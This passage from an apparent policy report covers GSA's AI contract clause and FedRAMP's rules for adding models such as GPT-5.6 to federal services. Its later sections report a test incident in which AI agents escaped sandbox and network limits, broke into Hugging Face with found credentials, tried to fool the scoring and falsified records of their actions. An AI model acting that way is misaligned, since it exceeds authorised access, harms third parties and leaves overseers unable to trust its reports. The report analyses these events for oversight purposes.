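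GSA's right to suspend a model at any time makes this worry more serious. GSA does not have to disclose its reason or, at least under the March draft, its test questions, so a supplier that suspects a political motive would have trouble proving it. Suppliers under the new OneGov deals lose little legally, however, because an agency with no minimum purchase could already stop using a model whenever it liked. The right matters more in a contract for a custom system, where the supplier expects years of payments.

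The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw "many improvements" but thought several parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

### Effects on purchases

The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA has not published figures comparing orders before and after it. The largest suppliers have not left. Anthropic's new deal came eight days after the clause took effect, and Google extended its offer four weeks after it took effect. Neither proves that suppliers can easily accept the clause, since contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

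A common clause should save agencies time, since each would otherwise have to write its own terms to satisfy OMB's memoranda. It gives contractors more work before a sale, because they have to check their subcontractors, collect written assurances from them and document the process. A developer that sells its own model directly has fewer companies to check than an integrator that combines several companies' models. The clause therefore probably favours companies such as OpenAI over those that resell or build on other companies' models, although GSA did not present this as an aim.

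The clause may also move some purchases away from GSA. Will reported in August that companies were warning they might seek government contracts elsewhere because of vague terms such as "unbiased AI principles". GSA has since removed much of the language they complained about, so they have less reason to leave. Leaving would free them only from GSA's wording, because OMB's memoranda apply to agencies whichever contract they use.

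GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. This put the terms into use quickly, but GSA still plans to propose a permanent rule and take comments on it. If a contractor rewrites its agreements with subcontractors now, it may have to rewrite them again for the permanent rule.

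## Security authorization and GPT-5.6 in government

Whatever price GSA negotiates, an agency also needs security approval before it can put its data into a cloud service. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models cleared this step quickly because OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Kelley revealed in an August article that the models reached federal customers on 10 July 2026, a day after their public release. Over the next three days, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

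### What FedRAMP checks

FedRAMP gives agencies a single security assessment of a cloud service that they can all reuse. It covers matters such as login access, encryption, logging, and how the provider finds flaws and reports incidents. ChatGPT Enterprise has approval at the Moderate level, for controlled but unclassified information. Each agency still decides whether to use the service.

On the older route, a provider usually needed an agency sponsor, wrote long descriptions of its security controls and hired an independent assessor. This commonly took a year or more. By July 2025, FedRAMP had issued 114 approvals that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, according to GSA (2025). Only four services had come through the new route, FedRAMP 20x, so most of the increase had another cause.

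Under 20x, a provider shows that it meets "Key Security Indicators", and automated checks replace much of the paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that after approval, providers must now report every quarter on incidents, flaws they have decided to accept and major changes to the service.

On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots for everyday use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a service had to keep agencies' data separate, be on GSA's Schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. Because agency demand was a formal criterion for priority, this is one of the clearest cases of buyers changing a security process.

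ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and planned to get the lower of two approvals, 20x Low, by early November. OpenAI (2026) announced the higher one, 20x Moderate, on 27 April 2026 for both ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the models into their own software. That was just over eight months after ChatGPT Enterprise received priority. (Kelley dates the first approval of a government version of ChatGPT to January 2025, but this is hard to square with FedRAMP's list and may refer to ChatGPT Gov, a separate product that agencies install themselves.)

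### How a new model enters an approved service

FedRAMP used to require providers to get permission for many significant changes to an approved service, which encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers on the older route could switch to notifying agencies. FedRAMP wanted agencies to get the latest capabilities "without undue delay". Gregory Barbaccia had just become acting head of the GSA office that oversees FedRAMP. In April, he told agencies to wait for news about Mythos.

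The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from 24 June. The provider decides which category a change belongs to:

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Adding computing capacity | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
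| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it | 30 business days before the change, again 10 days before, and more afterwards |

For AI, whether a change counts as adaptive or transformative depends mainly on what happens to the data. This protects confidentiality but has little to do with how a model behaves. The rules list a new model as an example of an adaptive change, and FedRAMP left that example unchanged when it edited other parts of the rules in October. Few providers are therefore likely to volunteer for the longer process for transformative changes, although they could argue that an unpredictable model "alters the service risk profile", which is one of the tests for that category.

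Notices must include an analysis of the change's effect on business or security, along with any new risks the provider has identified. An agency that objects can then stop using the model. An earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, expected agency officials to account for the risk of such changes when they approved a service, which in practice means accepting models that do not exist yet.

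FedRAMP can require a particular provider to delay changes or seek approval first, as part of a corrective action plan. The rules do not require this for a new model, however capable it is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face.

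On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first blamed the Hugging Face incident on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later it said the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed most of the attack to the prototype. Sol agents had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI did not name Terra or Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, as participants.

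Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but expected it to help the group.

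OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it matters to an agency that relies on an agent's own record of its work. FedRAMP's checks on logging might not catch this, because a service can have secure logs of who used it while an agent misreports its actions.

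METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also could not run the prototype itself.

### What agencies could have known

| 2026 | GPT-5.6 and the government | The break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 26 June | Limited preview begins | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
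| 10 July | Federal customers get the models | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| Late July | Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services get the models | |
| 24 August | Terra and Luna reach Amazon's government cloud | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |

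The break-in happened after GPT-5.6 became available, so no agency could have reviewed it before then. Federal testers had examined the models during the June preview, and the warning signs from May and June might have helped them. OpenAI wrote in August that the significance of the agents' communications had not been apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July, so the company probably did not give the government a clear warning.

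After 21 July, agencies had an incident to review. On 23 July FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of companies with a careless approach to security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." ChatGPT Enterprise kept its authorization, and the health department's staff got the models at about that time. There is no public sign that the department or any other agency reviewed the incident first. By the time the detailed findings came out, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) had announced a second route into government.

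OpenAI might have mentioned the break-in in a FedRAMP notice about the added models. If it finished adding the models on 10 July, the ten business days for sending the notice would have ended on 24 July, three days after it disclosed the break-in. But existing services do not have to follow this version of the rules until 2027, and providers send these notices to customers instead of publishing them. OpenAI might also have left the break-in out of its quarterly reports, since it found no effect on customers' data or its products and could reasonably treat the break-in as outside the authorized service.

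### Whether the test says much about office use

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards its customers have. It later found that the rate at which a model attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The tasks were also unusual, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

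The government's version of ChatGPT also let a model do less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version offered only chat in October, and its search feature used stored copies of web pages. A model has little opportunity to attack anyone when an employee uses such a chatbot to shorten a memo.

This defence works well for the chatbot but less well for the API. An agency that builds its own agent writes its own instructions and chooses its own tools, so OpenAI's hundredfold figure may not apply. AWS advertised the models to government customers for "autonomous coding agents" and advanced cybersecurity research, both much closer to the July test than office work is. By November, OpenAI also listed programming and automation among the features of its government desktop product.

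Other tests suggest that the behaviour was not limited to ExploitGym. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had caught all five frontier models it tested trying to cheat on hacking tasks, in 8 to 14% of cases. About half of Sol's cheating runs involved attacking a system other than the intended target. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had gone beyond their limits in tests by two outside partners, again with reduced safeguards. These were all hacking tests, so they do not show how often a model would behave this way while processing benefit claims.

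The case for speed also depends on what an agency would use while it waited. OpenAI wrote when it received the April authorization that "public servants should not have to wait." Agencies already had GPT-5.5, so another month without GPT-5.6 would have made little difference to drafting and summarising. The delay could matter more to a team looking for flaws in government code.

A sensible compromise would be to allow new models in chat immediately but require evidence about their behaviour before they can run code or act on other systems. FedRAMP could do this by treating that added access as a transformative change. The 30-business-day notice would be too long, though, because a company moving at Google's pace this autumn would release about three more models in those six weeks. A shorter notice with test results attached would be more useful.

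GSA's contract clause only partly fills the gap, because it lets the government test models but doesn't require a test before agencies get a new one. New models keep arriving, and by November OpenAI was offering agencies every flagship GPT model that was in its commercial API.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful test would run GPT-5.6 in the settings agencies use, including agents built through the API. Testers could assign ordinary office tasks and make some impossible, for example by removing a file or denying a permission. They would then count how often the model stops to ask for help and how often it tries to get around the obstacle. If it almost never tries to get around obstacles, OpenAI's defence holds for agents as well as chat. Even occasional attempts to use someone else's password would justify a review before agencies get the model.

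Even if testers ran 10,000 tasks without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. An agency that ran a million such tasks a year might then have up to 300 violations. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which is a concern because the July agents paid attention to how they were being scored. Records from real government use since July would help with both problems, if agencies keep logs that an agent cannot alter.

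Investigators also need to know what caused the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research prototype. If Sol's training encouraged the same behaviour, the prototype's conduct is a warning about Sol, the model agencies use; otherwise, Sol's smaller part in the attack is a better guide to how it will behave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry requires, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

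The losses from delay are easier to measure. The health department's staff received GPT-5.6 about two weeks after it became available to federal customers. Comparing their work with that of an agency that started on 10 July would give a rough estimate of what they lost by waiting.
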